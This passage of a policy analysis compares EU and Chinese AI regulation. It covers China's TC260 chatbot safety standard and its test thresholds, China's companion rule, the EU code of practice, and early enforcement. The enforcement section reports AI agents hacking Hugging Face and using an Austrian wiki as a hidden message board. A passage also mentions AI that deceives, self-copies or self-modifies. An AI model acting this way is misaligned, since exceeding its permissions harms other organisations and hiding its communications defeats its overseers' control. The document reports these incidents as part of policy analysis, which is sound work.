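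An EDPB official has said that the planned guidelines will include transparency, risk assessments, bias checks and accountability, with concrete examples. They may also let an organisation put its fundamental rights assessment and its data protection assessment in one document. This would probably not weaken either duty if the organisation still had to answer both sets of questions.

The AI Office has moved faster on a text that it controls, the template for the fundamental rights assessment. It published a draft in November 2026, with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the draft follows the structure of the Act's article on the assessment and that organisations will have to use the final version. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, so the draft and final text can be compared later.

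### Missing standards or competitiveness?

The official case for the delay is that companies lacked the means to comply. The Act requires developers to make high-risk systems accurate and robust, but the technical standards meant to explain how to test for that were late. According to the European Parliament and Council, many of the national bodies that would supervise companies or check their products weren't ready either. A small manufacturer would have had to guess what the law required and might have paid to do the work twice. Even the EDPB and EDPS accepted that some of the reasons for the delay might be "at least partially objective".

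But the institutions that granted the delay had caused some of the problem. National governments had been slow to set up their authorities. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk, due by February 2026, were still in draft when the omnibus became law in July. People whom a biased system might harm have lost 16 months of protection partly because public bodies missed their deadlines.

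Missing standards also explain only part of the package. They don't explain why companies can publish less about their exemptions or why the literacy duty became softer. The law cites the burden on smaller firms for the literacy change, and competitiveness and innovation for the rules on regulated products. Critics who say the EU traded protection for competitiveness have the better argument on these provisions, although the loss of protection is fairly small.

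Competitiveness is a poor explanation for other parts of the law. If legislators had cared only about industry's costs, they would not have restored the strict test for sensitive data, kept the register, banned a new class of products, or given the AI Office the power to inspect companies' premises and impose daily penalties on those that obstruct it.

The dispute over the delay should become easier to judge in 2027. If standards are ready by then and the legislators postpone the duties again, they will need a different justification.

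## Do weakened duties return in technical standards and enforcement?

When agencies agree to require only "effective measures", somebody still has to decide which measures are effective. In China, TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee tied to the CAC, did much of that work. In the EU, the AI Office organised the writing of a code of practice for general-purpose models. If bargaining between co-authors weakened a duty, the duty should be easier to restore in a text that one agency controls.

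### A numerical test for chatbots

The 2023 generative AI rule requires a security assessment for services that can sway public opinion, but it sets no criteria for what a model must do to pass. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) supplied criteria seven months later. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the document as setting a clear standard for the assessment. A revised version, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), became a national standard in April 2025 and took effect that November.

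Both versions list 31 risks in five groups and suggest a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Example | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Inciting people to subvert state power | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Discrimination by gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property | 20 |
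| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's physical or mental health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information | 20 |

The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. People check one sample and software checks another.

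In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of 300 sampled questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of another 300 that it should answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question.

A company may not use a source of training data if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, people must check at least 4,000 items of the data, and at least 96 percent of those must be clean.

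However, a single pass mark can hide failure on a whole subject. The minimum numbers of questions add up to 1,130, so in a bank of 2,000 the company chooses the subjects of the other 870. If the bank has only 20 questions on physical and mental health, a model that answers all of them harmfully loses about one percentage point and could still pass comfortably. The questions that a model should refuse need to cover only the first two groups, political content and discrimination, so dangerous health advice may not get this second test.

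The 90 percent mark is also looser than the 2023 rule, which bans a service from generating forbidden content at all. A model can pass with 100 bad answers out of 1,000. The test questions are meant to provoke bad answers, and no model would pass if the regulator required a perfect score. The ban still applies to a service after its model passes.

### Which of the softened duties came back

The national standard restored few of the duties that the seven agencies had softened or dropped in 2023.

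| CAC draft, April 2023 | Seven-agency rule, July 2023 | National standard, 2025 | Restored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is true and accurate | Effective measures to improve accuracy | Technical measures to reduce errors, with no pass mark | No |
| Training data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Effective measures to improve these qualities | Several sources for each language; accuracy checks on labelled data | Partly |
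| No discriminatory output based on who the user is | Effective measures against discrimination | Nine kinds of discrimination count as failures in the 90 percent test | Partly |
| Prevent a repeat of banned output within three months | Correct the model, with no deadline | Fix problems promptly; update test questions monthly | Partly |
| Measures against addiction for all users | Minors only | Guardians can limit minors' use | No |
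| No profiling of users from their inputs | Absent | Users can stop the company from training on their inputs | No |
| Security assessment for every public service | Only services that can sway opinion or mobilise people | Mainly the same services | No |

Accuracy is the clearest case of a duty that stayed vague. An assessor checks whether the company has technical measures to improve accuracy, but not how often the chatbot is wrong. Assessors mostly check training data for forbidden, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful material, so a data set can pass and still contain many errors. The standard is stricter about data that people or software have labelled to teach a model a task. The company must sample each batch and redo it if the labels are inaccurate.

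Political content got the most detailed treatment, as one would expect from a committee close to the CAC. The CAC's main mission less easily explains why the standard calls for as many questions on each kind of discrimination as on each kind of political content. The difficulty of testing may matter as much as priorities, since a tester can recognise an insult about someone's age quite quickly, but checking whether billions of passages are true is close to impossible.

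About 40 organisations helped TC260 draft the standard, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. An institute of the industry ministry is listed first, and the others include an institute of the police ministry and the NDRC's State Information Center. The standard is therefore a poor example of a text that one agency controls, although the list doesn't show what any of these bodies asked for.

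### How binding the standard is

The "GB/T" in a Chinese standard's number marks it as voluntary, but this standard gets its force from the registration process, which Chinese officials call filing. According to its introduction, the standard supports filing, testing and evaluation. A company that ignored it would have trouble showing that its chatbot was ready for the public.

Under the 2024 document, a company could assess itself or hire someone else to do it. At least three responsible people had to sign the report, though one person could sign in two roles. A company that missed a requirement had to explain why and could report that it met the requirements "partially". The document did not say whether the CAC would accept partial compliance.

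The 2025 version moved the refusal thresholds into an appendix "for reference", while the 90 percent mark stayed in the main text. The 2024 version required a company to act, for example by suspending the service, if a user entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day, but the 2025 version lets the company set the number. In the introduction to its translation, CSET says the final standard is more detailed than an earlier draft but doubts that its stricter parts are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

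The 2024 version told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of this. The later version, the national standard, doesn't include the passage in its requirements or list of risks, and ministries didn't have to sign jointly again to remove it.

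TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI for weapons, two dangers that the joint rules barely mention. But the framework is advisory, so a company breaks no law by ignoring it.

In 2026 the committee turned to agents. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the committee's 90-page report identifies 11 threats, mostly near-term ones such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use. The report also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. TC260 plans eight new standards and has given six priority for the next year or two. (The newsletter's publisher, Concordia AI, belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety, so it knows the work well but isn't independent of it.) These standards could become real constraints if the CAC ties them to registration, as it did with the chatbot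 standard.

### What the registration figures can show

In China, 64 generative AI services completed national filing in 2023, 238 in 2024 and 446 in 2025, for a total of 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had also registered 955 applications that run on a model somebody else had already filed.

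Hundreds of companies have completed the assessment, so it is a working procedure. The figures are much weaker evidence of how strict it is, because the notices include only services that passed, not those that failed, were withdrawn or were never submitted. The growth from 64 to 446 a year could mean that companies got better at meeting the requirements, officials became more lenient, or more companies built chatbots.

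The latest notice lists 133 services that completed filing in September and October, including one for human-like interaction. The previous notice, as reported in Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), mentions none. These numbers are small for an industry with many companion apps, but they can't show how many of those apps comply with the companion rule. Some may have filed earlier as ordinary chatbots, and the rule's separate safety assessments go to provincial offices.

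### A soft rule with a large effect

The companion rule affected the biggest platforms much more than its text suggests. The final version bans virtual partners only for minors, but Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen shut down their customised characters for everyone on 15 July 2026, the day the rule took effect, and that Tencent's Yuanbao had done so on 30 June. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million. The withdrawn tools had let people set up anything from a study tutor to a role-play character or a named companion (Quartz, 2026). Some users had modelled their characters on dead relatives.

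The rule's vague scope probably contributed to the withdrawal, since a company with hundreds of millions of users and a lot to lose may drop the whole feature rather than guess which characters are covered. A vague duty can be stricter in practice than a precise one if companies fear the regulator. But the withdrawal isn't purely a gain in safety, because some of those users lost a harmless study tutor.

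Smaller apps kept running, however, and ByteDance sent Doubao's users to its own companion app, Maoxiang. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated the day the rule took effect, said only that the app "may" require age verification. Users or their guardians mostly had to turn on the protected mode themselves. Once on, that mode is strict, leaving only four characters, all teachers or tutors. But a teenager can easily avoid it, and so get around the ban on virtual partners for minors, by registering with an adult's identity or phone number.

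### Is Chinese enforcement lenient?

Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China regulates AI leniently on purpose. She says the country's AI laws give the public little protection and mainly signal state support to companies. This leniency may help Chinese companies in the short term, but regulators could then react too late to prevent an accident. If Zhang is right, even a safety provision that survives every negotiation can have very little effect.

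Some of the evidence supports this. According to the Carnegie Endowment, many provisions in the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis were too vague to enforce, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy". (The same rules did push platforms to let users switch off algorithmic recommendations.) Maoxiang's loose age checks are a more recent example, although they date from the first days of the rule and the CAC may have acted since.

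Other evidence goes against it. The CAC said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a 2025 campaign, including tools for making fake nude images and services that had skipped registration. In January 2026, a court heard the appeal in China's first case of an AI service provider sentenced over pornographic content, according to a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The firm's February bulletin lists a CAC crackdown on false information that lacked AI labels.

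Nearly all of these cases concern what AI systems produce. Chinese enforcement is more selective than lenient, and focuses mostly on forbidden content and the largest platforms. Police seem less likely to contact a company that neglects a duty on accuracy or emotional dependence than one that neglects a duty on pornography, although these duties have the same legal status.

### The EU's code of practice

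The AI Act leaves most of the method for addressing systemic risks (large-scale harms that could spread across society) to the code of practice. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the code, with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers, campaign groups and others. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text on 10 July 2025.

| Issue | March 2025 draft | July 2025 code | Change |
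|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Same four | Same |
| Other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights | Companies may consider them | Companies must follow a process to identify them | Stronger |
| Outside scrutiny before release | Independent assessment of systemic risks, with exceptions | Independent evaluation of the model, with exceptions | Narrower |

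The first two drafts also put large-scale discrimination on the compulsory list. The March draft made it optional, and the final code brought it back only as part of the general search for other risks. A company therefore has to look for a risk of discrimination but can conclude that its model doesn't pose one.

The requirement for outside evaluation survived objections from technology lobbies. A company can skip the evaluation if its new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and couldn't find qualified evaluators. Even with these exceptions, the requirement goes further than TC260's, which lets a Chinese company do its own assessment.

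The experts' drafts lost some protection even though no ministries had to co-sign them, so dilution doesn't require joint authorship by agencies. But the code, which was meant to explain the law, also added named risks, outside testing and rules on who inside a company is responsible to a short legal duty. Under its Commitment 8, a developer must assign four kinds of responsibility for risk, from oversight to independent assurance, and give those responsible enough money, staff and computing power. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission department that contains the AI Office, explains this commitment and offers a checklist.

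Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the AI Office expects those that don't to meet the requirements of the code's three chapters some other way, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes of conduct instead of binding duties, but the code is now the standard for judging whether companies meet binding duties.

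### The first months of EU enforcement

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models, restrict or recall them, and fine their developers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers, most of which weren't already talking to the office informally (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. A false or incomplete answer can itself lead to a fine.

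A harder test came when AI agents attacked or misused other organisations' systems in a series of incidents. In July, one of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on a separate incident, in which its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the incident weeks before the company confirmed it, and that the Commission wouldn't say when it received the report.

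That month a Commission spokesman said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and raised the possibility of recalling models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking by their agents, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers this conduct. In November Uuk still described the Commission as questioning the two companies.

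None of these reports mentions a fine or a recall, but four months is too short a time to rule them out. The Commission also seems to expect long cases. Under its draft procedural rules, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to ten years in total (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

National authorities will handle much of the enforcement of the postponed duties on high-risk systems. Yicai reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, a step due in August 2025.

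### What a comparison of legal texts gets wrong

Some changes between a draft and a final text are easier to reverse later than others. A standard or code can specify what counts as "effective measures", so changing a duty of result to a duty of conduct may end up reducing protection only slightly. But a standard or code can't easily cover people or systems that the law leaves out. TC260 could define the security assessment in great detail but couldn't extend it to services that the seven agencies had exempted, and the EU's code doesn't help a job applicant whom the Act doesn't yet protect. Exemptions, deletions and delays are therefore better evidence of lost protection than vague wording is.

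A lead drafter that expects to control the later standard loses little by giving up precise wording during bargaining. The CAC may have accepted vague duties in July 2023 partly because TC260, a committee close to it, would fill them in. TC260 had released a first draft by October. But if the CAC had planned to recover everything this way, one would expect the standard to include a pass mark for accuracy by now, and it doesn't. Either the CAC couldn't find a workable test or it didn't care enough about accuracy to insist on one.

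Protection that returns through a standard is also easier to remove than a duty in the joint rule. The passage on deception and self-copying was in TC260's document for about a year before the national standard left it out, and few people outside the field would have noticed. To remove a duty from the joint rule, the CAC would have had to go back to six other agencies.
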